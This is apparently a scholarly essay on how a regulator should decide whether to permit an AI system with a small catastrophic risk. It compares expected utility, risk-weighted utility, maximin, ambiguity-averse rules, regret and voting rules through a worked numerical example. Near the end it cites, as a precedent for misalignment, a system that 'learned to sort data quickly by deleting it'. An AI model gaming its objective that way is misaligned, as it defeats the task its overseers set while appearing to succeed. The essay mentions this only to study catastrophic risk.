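The best amount depends heavily on the baseline risk and on how well the spending works. It would be zero if the baseline risk were 0.1% instead of 1%, or if the risk were 1% but the money were five times less effective. Across 10 million simulations with different assumptions, the best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of them. Each simulation finds the best policy for a government that knows all the figures. A government that does not know them has to choose one amount for all the cases together, so the average is not quite a recommendation.

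A severe harm justifies burdensome precautions only to the extent that they prevent it. In the running example, restriction removes the danger completely. If it removed only half, the regulator would permit the system even at her most worried adviser's credence of 1%, because with a severity weight of 3, restricting would avoid an expected loss of 15 units but impose a loss of 20.

### Extra weight for worse outcomes

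So far, severity has affected only how bad the outcomes are. The philosopher Lara Buchak thinks it is also reasonable to care about how an option's good and bad outcomes are distributed. Her *Risk and Tradeoffs* compares two people who would both take $50 over a coin flip for $100 or nothing. Alice needs exactly $50 for a bus ticket and has little use for more. Bob would enjoy the second $50 as much as the first, but he wants to be sure of getting something. Expected utility theory has to explain both choices by diminishing marginal utility, which seems wrong for Bob.

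Diminishing marginal utility also can't easily explain people's choices about small and large bets together. The economist Matthew Rabin considered someone who would refuse a coin flip between losing $100 and gaining $110 at any level of wealth. If diminishing marginal utility explains this, the person must also refuse a coin flip between losing $1,000 and gaining any amount at all, which hardly anyone would do. A regulator who estimated γ from people's caution about small bets would therefore get a value far too high to use for a catastrophe.

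The Allais paradox is another example. Most people prefer $1 million for certain to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. But they also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. No assignment of utilities to the three sums makes both choices maximise expected utility.

Buchak's alternative is risk-weighted expected utility. For an option with two possible outcomes, let q be the probability of the better one. The option's value is

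u(worse) + r(q) × [u(better) − u(worse)],

where r is a function that describes the person's attitude to risk. If r(q) = q, this is ordinary expected utility. Buchak often uses r(q) = q², which makes a coin flip for $100 or nothing worth only $25 to someone who values every dollar equally. With more than two outcomes, the calculation starts from the worst and adds each step up to the next outcome, weighted by r of the probability of doing at least that well.

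In the running example, with each unit counting equally, the worse outcome of permitting the system is −1,000 and the better outcome is 0, with probability 1 − p. If p is 1% and the regulator squares the probability of the better outcome, permitting the system is worth −1,000 + 0.99² × 1,000, or −19.9. Restricting it is worth −20, so she narrowly permits it. If she cubes the probability instead, permitting it is worth −29.7 and she restricts it. If she cubes the probability but sets p to the advisers' average credence of 0.47%, permitting it is worth −13.9 and she permits it.

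These figures are almost the same as those for a severity weight of 3. For a rare catastrophe, the exponent in r works like a severity weight, because 1 − (1 − p)³ is close to 3p when p is small. The two differ more for likelier events. At a probability of 50%, squaring raises the weight on the catastrophe only to 75%, a factor of 1.5. If r is zero for every probability below 1, only the worst outcome counts, and the rule becomes maximin.

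None of this is ambiguity aversion. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) separates a dislike of bad outcomes from a dislike of unknown probabilities. Ellsberg's urns show the difference. Someone who squares her probabilities but thinks red and black equally likely in both urns has no reason to prefer either urn. No other credence could make her prefer the urn with the known mix both when she bets on red and when she bets on black.

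In public policy, the regulator is taking risks with other people's lives and may not know how much risk they would accept. Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, argues that policymakers should then presume that people put as much weight on worse outcomes as a reasonable person could. She offers this as an alternative to the strong precautionary principle, because it still gives some weight to better outcomes and to the costs of precaution. Her argument favours caution, but the regulator still has to decide how much weight is reasonable. Squaring and cubing both look reasonable, yet they lead to opposite decisions at a 1% risk.

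Buchak's theory is controversial. Pettigrew (2020), in *Risk, rationality and expected utility theory*, argues that the orthodox theory can accommodate every preference that hers can, for example by including people's attitudes to risk in their utilities. Clatterbuck and colleagues prefer to keep the two separate, even where the resulting choices are the same. They point out that two diners may both avoid a popular restaurant, one because she might not get a table and the other because he dislikes the food. A regulator also has reason to keep attitudes to risk separate from utilities, because she needs to know what she has already counted.

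### Tiny probabilities and fat tails

If a larger harm always lowers the threshold, someone can justify almost any restriction by describing a big enough catastrophe. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. Price acknowledges it and replies that society has to rely on the expertise of the people raising the alarm, and that the probabilities claimed for AI are far from tiny. The second reply is right about many published estimates. But it doesn't help a regulator who thinks the true probability is one in a million, which is when a low threshold would make the most difference.

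The problem is most obvious when the loss includes all the people who might live in the future. Suppose counting them raised L from 1,000 units to a billion. The threshold at k = 1 would fall to two in 100 million, and the differences between the advisers' estimates would no longer matter. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, accept that an argument of this kind goes too far for a democratic government, because it implies reducing existential risk even if the present generation had to make extreme sacrifices. They argue that standard cost-benefit analysis supports much more spending on catastrophe prevention without this argument. Jones's spending figures also suggest that more spending is justified.

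Ignoring every probability below some cutoff can let small risks accumulate. A regulator who ignored risks of one in 100,000 could approve 10,000 systems at that level, one by one, and end up with almost a 10% chance of catastrophe if the risks were independent. Looking at the size of the loss is a more promising way to find a solution.

The economist Martin Weitzman raised a related problem for climate policy in 2009. A probability distribution has a fat tail if the probability of a loss falls only slowly as the loss gets larger. Millner's *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks* reports that recent theory following Weitzman suggests that scientific uncertainty about greenhouse gases makes fat-tailed risks inevitable, and that climate policy is highly sensitive to them. In the most extreme case, the expected loss is infinite, which would justify almost any sacrifice to reduce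 it under an expected-loss calculation.

This can happen when the regulator faces a series of possible catastrophes instead of the single 1,000-unit one. Suppose a loss of 1,000 units has a probability of 0.2%, and each further loss is ten times larger and five times less likely than the one before. The first adds 2 units to the expected loss, the second 4, the third 8, and so on without end. If each further loss were twenty times less likely instead, the contributions would be 2, 1, 0.5 and so on, and their total would never exceed 4. The regulator has seen few catastrophes of any size, so she would struggle to tell which series she faces.

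Nobody can lose more than all their wealth, but the resulting loss of utility may have no limit. In the earlier calculation with 1,500 units of wealth and γ = 2, a catastrophe that left 500 units had a severity weight of about 3. The weight would be 148 if 10 units were left and 1,480 if only one were left, and it grows without limit as the remaining wealth approaches zero. Millner reports that some of Weitzman's critics question this behaviour of the utility function, while others doubt that the tails are fat or that the result matters for cost-benefit analysis.

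An upper bound on the loss makes the expected loss finite. Jones has one because he sets the utility of death at zero and infers the value of life from what people and governments pay for safety, so extinction is a terrible but finite loss. But the choice of bound can still determine the decision. In the fat-tailed series, the regulator permits the system if the bound is 100,000 units, which gives an expected loss of 14, but restricts it if the bound is a million, which gives 30. These figures leave out losses above the bound; counting them at the bound would raise both a little without changing either decision. Data on probabilities can't settle where the bound should be. Broome (2013) argues in *A small chance of disaster*, which is about climate change, that whether a small chance of disaster should dominate a decision depends on a moral judgement of how bad the disaster would be.

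### What the severity weight should include

The severity weight k should cover only what the regulator has left out of L. If L counts only lost income, k has to cover everything else that makes a catastrophe worse, including the deaths. If L values each life at $10 million, it already includes much more than lost earnings, and raising k because "lives matter more than money" would count the same concern twice. Extinction may also be worse than the same number of deaths spread over time. Jones notes that his model treats a 10% chance of extinction like the certain death of 10% of the population, although many people think extinction is worse. The regulator can include that judgement in L or k, but not both.

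Curvature and risk-weighting can also overlap. A curvature of 2 gives a severity weight of about 3 in the 1,500-unit calculation, and squaring the probabilities roughly doubles that weight. Together they lower the threshold to 0.34%, so the regulator would restrict if she used the average credence. Applying both is legitimate if her figure for γ reflects only how much people value different levels of wealth. But if she inferred γ from how people choose between gambles, it already includes some of their dislike of bad outcomes, and she shouldn't count all of that dislike again through risk-weighting.

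In the running example, the severity weight of 3 includes both diminishing marginal utility and any extra weight for worse outcomes. It doesn't include the advisers' disagreement, which concerns p, or the option value of waiting for better evidence. The regulator should fix the weight before she considers either. Otherwise she could see that 3 is too low to justify restriction on the average credence and raise it to 4.3 without saying whether she was worried about the size of the catastrophe or about her advisers' disagreement. With the weight fixed at 3 and the average credence used for p, permitting the system is 6 units better than restricting it, and any case for restriction based on ambiguity has to make up that difference.

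## Worst-case and ambiguity-averse decision rules

With the severity weight fixed at 3, permitting the system has an expected loss of 3, 9 or 30 units, depending on which adviser is right. The average is 14 units, less than the 20-unit loss from restricting it.

She would restrict because of the disagreement alone only if her rule added more than 6 units to that average. This addition is her ambiguity premium, the extra loss she would accept for certain to avoid not knowing the probabilities. Decision theorists have proposed many rules that produce such a premium, and in this example some lead her to restrict and others do not.

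### The worst outcome

Maximin uses no probabilities at all. If w(a, s) measures how well option a turns out in state of the world s, the rule is to choose the option with the largest value of

min over s of w(a, s).

The worst outcome of permitting the system is a loss of 3,000 units and the worst outcome of restricting it is a loss of 20, so the regulator restricts. She would do the same at k = 1, or if every adviser put the probability of catastrophe at one in a trillion. The size of the catastrophe hardly matters either, because she would restrict for any possible loss above 20 units.

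The statistician Abraham Wald advocated maximin for decisions under deep uncertainty. Such a rule needs no information about likelihoods, which Heal and Millner (2015), in *Should climate policy account for ambiguity?*, consider a great advantage when there is no such information but a potentially serious limitation when there is some. This regulator has some, since none of her advisers puts the probability above 1%, but maximin does not use their estimates.

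### The worst credible estimate

A less extreme rule, maxmin expected utility, comes from a theorem that Gilboa and Schmeidler published in 1989. The regulator starts with a credal set C, the set of probability estimates that she refuses to rule out. She judges each option by whichever estimate in C is least favourable to it, and chooses the option with the largest value of

min over p in C of EU(a, p),

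where EU(a, p) is the expected utility of option a under estimate p. If C contains her three advisers' estimates, permitting the system counts as a loss of 30 and restricting it as a loss of 20, so she restricts. In this example the rule reduces to asking whether the highest estimate in the set exceeds the threshold of 0.67%.

Maxmin expected utility also explains the usual choices between Ellsberg's urns. Suppose a bettor thinks that anywhere from 40% to 60% of the balls in Urn I could be red, with the rest black. At worst, a $100 bet on either colour from that urn is worth $40. The same bet is worth $50 from Urn II, which is known to be half red and half black. The bettor can justify preferring Urn II for both colours because the worst case for Urn I is 40% red when betting on red and 60% red when betting on black.

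Gilboa and Schmeidler derive the rule from axioms about preferences, as Savage did for expected utility. They weaken the standard independence axiom, which holds that mixing two options with the same third option should never reverse a preference between them. Their version requires this only when the third option has the same result in every state. They also add an axiom of uncertainty aversion, under which someone who is indifferent between two options should like a mixture of them at least as much as either. In Urn I, for example, tossing a fair coin to decide which colour to back gives a 50% chance of winning, whatever the urn contains, and so raises the worst-case value of the bet from $40 to $50.

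A regulator who finds this too pessimistic can also give some weight to the most favourable estimate. The α-maxmin rule, which extends an idea of the economist Leonid Hurwicz, scores each option as

α × (lowest expected utility in C) + (1 − α) × (highest expected utility in C).

At α = 1 this is maxmin expected utility. In the example, permitting the system counts as a loss of 30α + 3(1 − α), which exceeds 20 when α is greater than about 0.63. With equal weight on the two extremes, the loss is 16.5, so the regulator permits the system.

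The middle adviser still has no influence. At α = 0.6, the α-maxmin score for the loss from permitting is 19.2, so the regulator permits. If the middle adviser raised his credence from 0.3% to 0.95%, two of the three advisers would favour restriction and the average expected loss would rise to 20.5, but the α-maxmin score would stay at 19.2. Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) similarly object in *Tough enough?* that both rules give extreme estimates too much influence and moderate ones too little.

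### Using all the estimates

The smooth ambiguity model, which Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji published in 2005, takes every estimate into account. The regulator gives each estimate m a weight μ(m), with the weights adding up to one, and scores an option as

the sum over m of μ(m) × φ(EU(a, m)).

If φ is a straight line, the rule is ordinary expected utility with a pooled credence. If φ is concave, so that it flattens as expected utility rises, the estimates under which an option does badly count for more. Heal and Millner like that the rule separates two kinds of probability. The probabilities inside each model come from science, assuming the model is right, while the weights across models are the decision maker's own judgement.

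A common choice for φ is the exponential function φ(x) = −e^(−λx), where λ measures the strength of the aversion. With equal weights on the three advisers, permitting the system is then as bad as a certain loss of

(1/λ) × ln[(e^(3λ) + e^(9λ) + e^(30λ)) / 3].

| Aversion parameter λ | Equivalent certain loss | Ambiguity premium |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 14 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 17.5 | 3.5 |
| 0.087 | 20 | 6 |
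| 0.2 | 24.6 | 10.6 |
| Extremely large | 30 | 16 |

The regulator restricts once λ passes about 0.087. At that level, if she thought an option's expected loss was equally likely to be 0 or 10 units, she would treat it as a certain loss of about 6 instead of 5. If it was equally likely to be 0 or 30, she would treat it as about 23 instead of 15. So a parameter that looks mild when the estimates are close together can produce a large premium when they are far apart.

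The λ needed for restriction also depends on how the regulator weights her advisers. If she gave her most worried adviser half the weight and the others a quarter each, the average expected loss would be 18, and a λ of only about 0.028 would be enough. An observer who saw her restrict could not tell whether she disliked ambiguity or trusted that adviser more.

Heal and Millner show that when policy can vary by degrees, as emissions cuts can, the smooth model shifts the weights on the estimates by multiplying each one's weight by the slope of φ at that estimate's expected utility. For a regulator with λ at 0.087 who is considering slightly tightening a permissive rule, the most worried adviser's weight rises from a third to about 80%.

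Robust control starts from a single model instead of a panel. The economists Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent applied it to monetary policy. Dominitz and Manski (2026), in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, describe how a central bank would use it. The bank takes one approximating model, considers every alternative within a fixed distance of it, and chooses the policy with the best worst case. The distance is relative entropy, which measures how easily data could tell two models apart. For a catastrophe with probability p under the approximating model and q under the alternative, it is

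q × ln(q/p) + (1 − q) × ln[(1 − q)/(1 − p)].

Suppose the regulator's approximating model gives her advisers' average credence of 0.47%. She restricts if her maximum distance is large enough to include an estimate above 0.67%, which means a distance of about 0.00038. Distinguishing those two probabilities with odds of 20 to 1 would take roughly 7,900 independent trials on average. The regulator has no such record, so she would find it hard to defend a smaller maximum distance on the data alone. But she still has to choose the distance, as she does α and λ.

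### Regret

Savage proposed minimax regret for situations with little information. Regret is the shortfall from the best available choice, and the rule selects the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. "Best available choice" has at least three meanings here, and they do not all lead to the same decision.

Savage's original rule ignores probabilities and compares options outcome by outcome. Permitting the system is 2,980 units worse than restricting it if the catastrophe happens, while restricting is only 20 units worse if it does not, so the regulator restricts.

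Dominitz and Manski use a different version for a clinician who doesn't know the probability that a patient is ill. They compare each option with the best option at each possible probability. If the most worried adviser is right, the regulator who permits loses 30 units in expectation when she could have lost 20, a regret of 10. If the least worried adviser is right, the regulator who restricts loses 20 when she could have lost 3, a regret of 17. Permitting has the smaller maximum regret, so she permits. With two options of this kind, the rule amounts to acting on the midpoint between the highest and lowest estimates, which here is 0.55% and below the threshold.

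*Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (Halpern and Leung, 2012) defines the third version, minimax expected regret. It calculates the regret for each outcome, then averages these regrets under each probability estimate. The expected regret is up to 1% of 2,980, or 29.8, for permitting and up to 99.9% of 20, or just under 20, for restricting, so the regulator restricts. This version compares her with someone who knows whether the catastrophe will happen, while the clinician's version compares her with someone who knows only its probability. A regulator can reasonably hope to know the probability, so the clinician's version seems to suit ambiguity better.

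| Rule | Permitting (k = 3) | Restricting (k = 3) | Choice at k = 3 | Choice at k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss, average credence | 14 | 20 | Permit | Permit |
| Maximin | 3,000 | 20 | Restrict | Restrict |
| Maxmin expected utility | 30 | 20 | Restrict | Permit |
| α-maxmin, α = 0.5 | 16.5 | 20 | Permit | Permit |
| α-maxmin, α = 0.7 | 21.9 | 20 | Restrict | Permit |
| Smooth model, λ = 0.05 | 17.5 | 20 | Permit | Permit |
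| Smooth model, λ = 0.1 | 20.8 | 20 | Restrict | Permit |
| Minimax regret, by outcome | 2,980 | 20 | Restrict | Restrict |
| Minimax regret, by estimate | 10 | 17 | Permit | Permit |
| Minimax expected regret | 29.8 | 20 | Restrict | Permit |

Without the severity weight, only the two rules that ignore probabilities lead to restriction, since every estimate is then below the threshold.

An option's regret also depends on which other options are available. Halpern and Leung imagine a robot that falls downstairs while delivering 1,000 cupcakes. It can carry on, go back for new ones, or stop and count the broken cakes, and minimax regret favours counting. Suppose the robot also has a fourth option, which doubles both the possible gain and the possible loss from carrying on. Minimax regret doesn't select this option, because its maximum regret is larger than that of counting, but adding it makes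 the rule favour carrying on. Adding options never changes how maxmin expected utility ranks the existing ones.

### Rules that leave options unranked

All the rules so far can compare any two options. The economist Truman Bewley did not require this of his rule. It ranks one option above another only if that option has higher expected utility under every estimate in the credal set. Two of the regulator's advisers favour permission and one favours restriction, so she can't rank the options.

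Bewley adds an assumption of inertia, under which people keep to the status quo unless an alternative is better on every estimate. When estimates disagree, a new AI system would therefore stay unreleased, while an identical one already on the market would remain there. Heal and Millner find the approach honest when information is very poor, but very conservative about ranking policies. Even if 999 out of 1,000 plausible estimates favoured the same policy, that policy would not count as better.

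Philosophers have related rules for deciding which options are acceptable. Maximality accepts an option unless some other option is better under every estimate. Mogensen and Thorstad's Liberal rule accepts an option only if it is the best one under at least one estimate. Both accept permission and restriction here. The two rules differ if the regulator can also issue a monitored licence that costs 14 units and removes 60% of the danger. Its expected losses under the three advisers' estimates are 15.2, 17.6 and 26. The licence isn't the best option under any of them, but it beats restriction under the first two and permission under the third, so maximality accepts it and the Liberal rule doesn't. A Conservative rule, which accepts only an option that is best under every estimate, would reject all three options.

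### Letting the advisers vote

Counting the estimates that favor each option would avoid the deadlock. Martin Starr's domain criterion picks the option that is best under the largest share of the estimates. Here it picks permission, which is best under two of the three. Mogensen and Thorstad compare the criterion to plurality voting, in which each voter backs one candidate.

They compare robust satisficing, a norm that Robert Lempert and colleagues at the RAND Corporation recommend for long-term policy under deep uncertainty, to approval voting. Each adviser approves every option that is good enough by their own estimate, and the option with the most approvals wins. If "good enough" means an expected loss of at most 20 units, all three advisers approve restriction and two approve permission, so restriction wins. If the limit is 15 units, permission wins two votes to none, and at 30 units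 the options tie.

Mogensen and Thorstad see an advantage in approval voting when a ballot splits one option into several versions. In their example, 60% of voters prefer a mixture of carbon taxes and subsidies and 40% prefer a tax alone. If the ballot lists two mixtures and their supporters split evenly, the tax wins a plurality vote with 40%. The regulator would face the same problem if she offered two kinds of release and her two more relaxed advisers preferred different ones, because the vote would be a three-way tie. Under approval voting, those two advisers could each support both releases.

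This advantage depends on a fixed limit. Lempert's group usually defines a satisfactory policy as one with small regret, and adding an option can change the regret of the others. If the advisers approved any option with a regret of 10 or less, permission would win by three votes to one. Mogensen and Thorstad prefer a fixed limit, partly because a catastrophe is still a catastrophe when nobody could have chosen better.

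Voting works easily with three advisers but not with a continuous range of estimates. Suppose the regulator can't rule out any probability from 0.1% to 2%. If she counts every percentage point equally, about 70% of the range lies above her threshold, so restriction wins. But permission wins if she counts every factor of ten equally, because about 63% of the range then lies below the threshold. To count the estimates, she has to choose how to measure the range, and that looks very much like assigning probabilities to them.

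Savage objected that probabilities over probabilities average out to a single probability, which takes the regulator back to expected utility. Mogensen and Thorstad suggest replying that if the right response to poor evidence is an imprecise opinion, then no estimate in the set is uniquely correct, and measuring the set doesn't assign each estimate a probability of being correct. They are not sure this will persuade people. The reply is especially awkward for a regulator who thinks one of her advisers is right but doesn't know which.

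### Choosing the credal set

"Worst case" can mean the worst outcome or the worst credible probability. The difference is large when a catastrophe is possible but unlikely. At k = 1, the worst outcome of permitting the system is a loss of 1,000 units, but the worst credible expected loss is only 10. A regulator preparing for the worst case would restrict the system under the first meaning and permit it under the second.

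The credal set connects the two meanings. If it contains only one estimate, maxmin expected utility is ordinary expected utility. If it contains every probability of catastrophe from 0 to 1, the estimate least favourable to permission is that catastrophe is certain, and the rule becomes maximin. Widening the set therefore moves the regulator from expected utility towards maximin without changing her stated rule.

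Gilboa and Schmeidler prove that anyone who obeys their axioms acts as if she had some credal set, which they infer from her choices. This theorem underlies the rule, but it doesn't determine how wide the set should be. A regulator who has heard estimates from 0.1% to 1% could obey every axiom while acting on a set from 0.3% to 0.6%. Her worst expected loss would then be 18, and she would permit. Including every adviser's estimate in the set is therefore a separate, cautious decision.

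Whoever decides which estimates are credible can largely determine the outcome. If the regulator dismissed her most worried adviser, the worst expected loss would fall from 30 to 9, and she would permit the system. If she accepted Roman Yampolskiy's 99%, the worst expected loss would rise to 2,970. Adding a hundred advisers who all said 0.1% would reduce the average expected loss from 14 to 3.3 but leave the worst at 30, so repeating an opinion can't manipulate maxmin expected utility. But an opponent can block the system by getting just one sufficiently pessimistic expert onto the panel, so the developer has to keep every such expert off it.

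An agency could set a standard of evidence for including an estimate. The economists Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider propose starting with a set of estimates and discarding any that make the observed data too unlikely compared with the others. Halpern and Leung object that the cutoff is somewhat arbitrary. They give each estimate a weight between 0 and 1, multiply its expected regret by that weight, and lower the weight as evidence against the estimate accumulates. In the running example, this weighted rule switches from restriction to permission if the most worried adviser's weight falls below about 0.67 while the others keep a weight of 1. Weighting avoids suddenly excluding an estimate, but somebody still has to choose the starting weights.

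The same issue arises for AI systems that make decisions themselves. In *Beyond Bayes-optimality*, Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues (2022) use a group of trained agents as the set and treat disagreement among them as a sign of ambiguity. One option they describe is to act on the worst-case model, as in maxmin expected utility. Another is to fall back on a default policy whenever the set is too large, whatever its members predict. A regulator who followed the second rule, restricting whenever her advisers disagreed by a factor of ten, would restrict this system even at k = 1, when all three advisers would permit it.

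### Possibilities outside the list

A credal set is usually a set of probabilities over a fixed list of possible states. Standard decision theory treats each state as either possible or impossible, which Dominitz and Manski think is too rigid for real decisions. They instead give each state a "degree of membership", a term from fuzzy set theory for a number between 0 and 1 that expresses how fully the state belongs on the list. Unlike probabilities, degrees of membership don't have to add up to 1, so a decision maker can raise one state's degree without lowering another's.

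They then propose three properties that any reasonable rule should have:

- If one option is at least as good as another in every state with positive membership, and better in some, the rule should rank it at least as high.
- Results in states with zero membership should not affect the choice.
- If the rule selects an option that would be best in a certain state, then raising that state's membership should not make the rule select an option that would not be best there.

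Dominitz and Manski extend three familiar rules by multiplying each result by its state's membership. The weighted versions of expected utility and minimax regret always have all three properties. Weighted maximin always has the first property but often lacks one of the others.

The regulator can see why by counting what society has left instead of what it loses. If society starts with 4,000 units, the catastrophe leaves 1,000 and restriction leaves 3,980. If the catastrophe has zero membership, every option scores zero in that state. Zero is then the worst score for both permission and restriction, so they tie, although permission is plainly better when a catastrophe is impossible.

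If the catastrophe has full membership and "no catastrophe" has a membership of 0.2, permission scores 800 at worst (0.2 × 4,000) and restriction scores 796 (0.2 × 3,980), so weighted maximin favours permission. If the membership of "no catastrophe" rises to 1, permission scores 1,000 at worst and restriction scores 3,980. It is absurd that the regulator now restricts because a safe outcome has become more credible.

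Both problems disappear if she counts losses as negative numbers. When "no catastrophe" has full membership, she then restricts once the catastrophe's membership passes 20/3,000, or 0.67%, which is also her probability threshold. Dominitz and Manski note that negative values can prevent the problem with impossible states. But their example of a violation of the third property also assumes negative values, and it works only with positive ones, because raising the membership of a state with a negative value lowers its score. The problems therefore arise because weighted maximin depends on where zero is set. This is still a serious weakness, since policy should not depend on whether she counts losses or what remains.

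Dominitz and Manski also allow for a residual state, which covers every possibility that nobody has listed. For this state, they only set bounds on how much better one option might be than another, without assigning a probability distribution over outcomes.

Suppose the regulator gives each of her advisers' estimates full membership and the residual state a membership of 0.01. She thinks restriction would be better than permission in the residual state by 100 to 5,000 units, or 1 to 50 units after weighting. Permission is better by a total of 18 units across the three listed estimates (17 + 11 − 10). Since 18 lies between 1 and 50, the membership-weighted version of expected utility cannot rank the options. Minimax regret by estimate can rank them, because the largest regret from permission rises from 10 to 50 while the largest from restriction stays at 17. The regulator therefore now restricts.

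Dominitz and Manski use such bounds to interpret the precautionary principle. They adopt Simon Grant and John Quiggin's account, in which a regulator chooses between an option with well-understood consequences and one open to unpleasant surprises. The residual state therefore strengthens the case for restriction because the regulator has assumed that surprises will favour it, and her bounds determine by how much. In the example, minimax regret still leads to permission if the upper bound is below 1,700 units. The regulator has no data for setting that bound, and Dominitz and Manski admit that a decision maker may also find it hard to give the residual state a degree of membership.

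## Is ambiguity aversion justified for a regulator?

With the severity weight fixed at 3, the regulator needs a reason to treat her advisers' disagreement as grounds for adding more than 6 units to the average expected loss of 14. Four arguments might supply one, based on how thin the evidence is, the special conditions under which maximin looks sensible, what officials owe the people they put at risk, and the value of caution as a habit. Each has to overcome a strong case for acting on a single probability.

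### The case for a single probability

Ellsberg's other experiment uses one urn with 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are blue or yellow in an unknown mix. Most people would rather bet on red than on blue, but would rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The second pair of bets is the first pair with yellow added as a winning colour. Savage's sure-thing principle holds that when two options have the same result in some event, that result should not affect the choice between them. In each pair, both bets have the same result if a yellow ball is drawn, so adding yellow gives nobody a reason to switch from red to blue.

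The inconsistency can cost money. In a post on the forum LessWrong, the pseudonymous writer So8res describes a man, "Sir Percy", whose credence that a coin landed heads ranges from 40% to 60%. One bet wins him 60 cents on heads and loses him 50 cents on tails, and a second bet does the reverse. He follows maxmin expected utility, so he refuses each bet on its own because its worst-case expected loss is 6 cents. He would accept both together, because they pay 10 cents however the coin landed. Anyone with a single credence would accept at least one of the bets.

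A regulator can make the same mistake. Suppose she receives a second application with the same cost and harm as the first, but with her advisers' worries reversed. The expected losses from permitting are 3, 9 and 30 units for the first system and 30, 9 and 3 for the second. If she judges the systems one at a time by maxmin expected utility, she restricts both and loses 40 units. If she judges them together, she permits both, because the expected loss is then 33, 18 or 33. Sir Percy defends himself by saying that he does better in the worst case. The regulator who judges the systems separately can't say this, because she loses 40 units for certain, while permitting both has a worst expected loss of 33. If she used the average credence, she would permit both systems whether she judged them separately or together.

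Some economists deny that unknown probabilities exist. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, quotes Milton Friedman's view that we may treat people "as if they assigned numerical probabilities to every conceivable event". Sunstein replies that an observer could also infer probabilities from his two Labradors' choices about cars and strangers, but this doesn't mean that the dogs never face uncertainty. He is right that a probability isn't good to act on just because it can be inferred from someone's choices, but the arguments from consistency are harder to answer.

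### Thin evidence supports no single number

In *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?*, Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2009) argue that consistency is only part of rationality, because a rational belief also needs support from evidence or reasoning. In an earlier paper, *Rationality of Belief*, they imagine a student who is deluded even though he may satisfy all of Savage's axioms. He is certain that he is a supremely gifted economist, and when he fails his exams, he concludes that his professors are not clever enough to appreciate him.

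They add that evidence can be too thin to support any particular probability. Suppose someone sees a poster for a talk on "Cydophines and Abordites" and knows neither word. A 50% probability that all cydophines are abordites looks neutral, but so does 25%, if she lists four ways the two groups could be related and treats them as equally likely.

They argue that it is therefore arbitrary to act on one number when an equally well-supported number would lead to a different decision. They imagine a government deciding whether to attack a country suspected of building nuclear weapons, when experts disagree about how close the country is to having them. If a probability of 90% would justify war and 20% would not, the government can't defend a war by simply picking 90%. It could keep to a default, such as peace, or admit that it has no precise estimate and prepare for the worst case.

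Gilboa and colleagues concede that neither response is perfectly rational, because defaults encourage a bias towards the status quo and maxmin expected utility violates the sure-thing principle. They suspect that some situations have no perfectly rational choice, and that violating the principle can be less irrational than inventing a probability. They also find the principle less compelling when it relies on events that nobody could observe. Showing that the two-urn choices violate it requires imagining draws from both urns, although the bettor draws from only one. The regulator is in a similar position, because if she restricts the system she will never learn what it would have done. But this defence doesn't help with the two applications, where the decisions that are inconsistent with each other are ones she could actually face.

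The main objection is that a credal set is arbitrary too. Nothing in the evidence shows that 1% is credible and 1.1% is not. If a regulator can't defend a credence of 0.47% over one of 0.7%, which falls on the other side of her threshold, she will also struggle to defend an upper limit of 1% over one of 0.6%.

A supporter can reply that the limits of the set come from the regulator's advisers, while a single number also requires her to decide how much weight each adviser deserves. The average gives them equal weight, and Sunstein thinks that treating possibilities as equally likely out of ignorance is no better than making some quite different assumption. But permission has the lower expected loss over a wide range of weights. If the other two advisers share the remaining weight equally, restriction does better only when the most worried adviser gets more than 58% of the total. Unless the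 evidence favours that adviser so strongly, the regulator can choose permission without defending any particular weights.

This check is closer to what Nehring (2009) recommends in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*. He accepts that good choices under ambiguity can violate the usual consistency conditions, but he thinks the aim should be robustness rather than avoiding ambiguity. The argument from thin evidence doesn't settle which aim is right. It gives the regulator a reason not to claim more precision than she has, but no reason to favour the highest estimate over the lowest. Without a further argument for caution, it supports neither maximin nor an ambiguity premium.

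### When maximin is reasonable

The philosopher John Rawls gave such an argument in *A Theory of Justice*, where he used maximin to choose principles for a just society. He thought it a sensible rule only in special circumstances, and Sunstein sets out his three conditions:

- The chooser cannot assign probabilities to the outcomes, or is extremely unsure of them.
- The chooser cares very little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
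- The other options have outcomes that one could hardly accept.

In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner based a precautionary principle on these conditions. He argued that when all three hold and the threat is realistic, society should take precautions against the worst case. He illustrates this with a choice between two options whose outcomes have unknown probabilities. The first leads to either getting $100 or being shot, and the second to either getting $50 or a slap on the wrist. Choosing the second gives up a chance of another $50, but that loss is small compared with being shot.

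Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, argues that AI is a prime case for maximin, the rule of choosing the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. He reasons that AI's future is uncertain and that most experts see a substantial risk of catastrophe, citing a survey in which most AI experts put the chance of extinction or its equivalent at 10% or more. He also argues that policymakers should not wait for precise probabilities, because governments already act on rough estimates of the dangers of pandemics and climate change.

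Tokson also answers Kapoor and Narayanan's claim that such estimates have no basis. He divides the path to extinction into three steps: developers build AI that is more capable than people, fail to align it with human interests, and thereby risk humanity being wiped out like other displaced species. Each step has precedents, including chess programs that beat every human, a system that learned to sort data quickly by deleting it, and invasive animals that wiped out native ones. An expert can estimate the probability of each step and multiply the three estimates.

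If this method works, however, it gives the regulator a probability, which weakens the case for maximin. Suppose she put the three steps at 50%, 40% and 50%, each given the earlier ones. The result is 10%, and permitting the system would bring an expected loss of 100 units even at k = 1, so she would restrict it under ordinary expected utility. Tokson could reply that the precedents show only that the threat is realistic, which is all Gardiner requires. But maximin would then require the same response to a threat that barely counts as realistic as to one that is almost certain.

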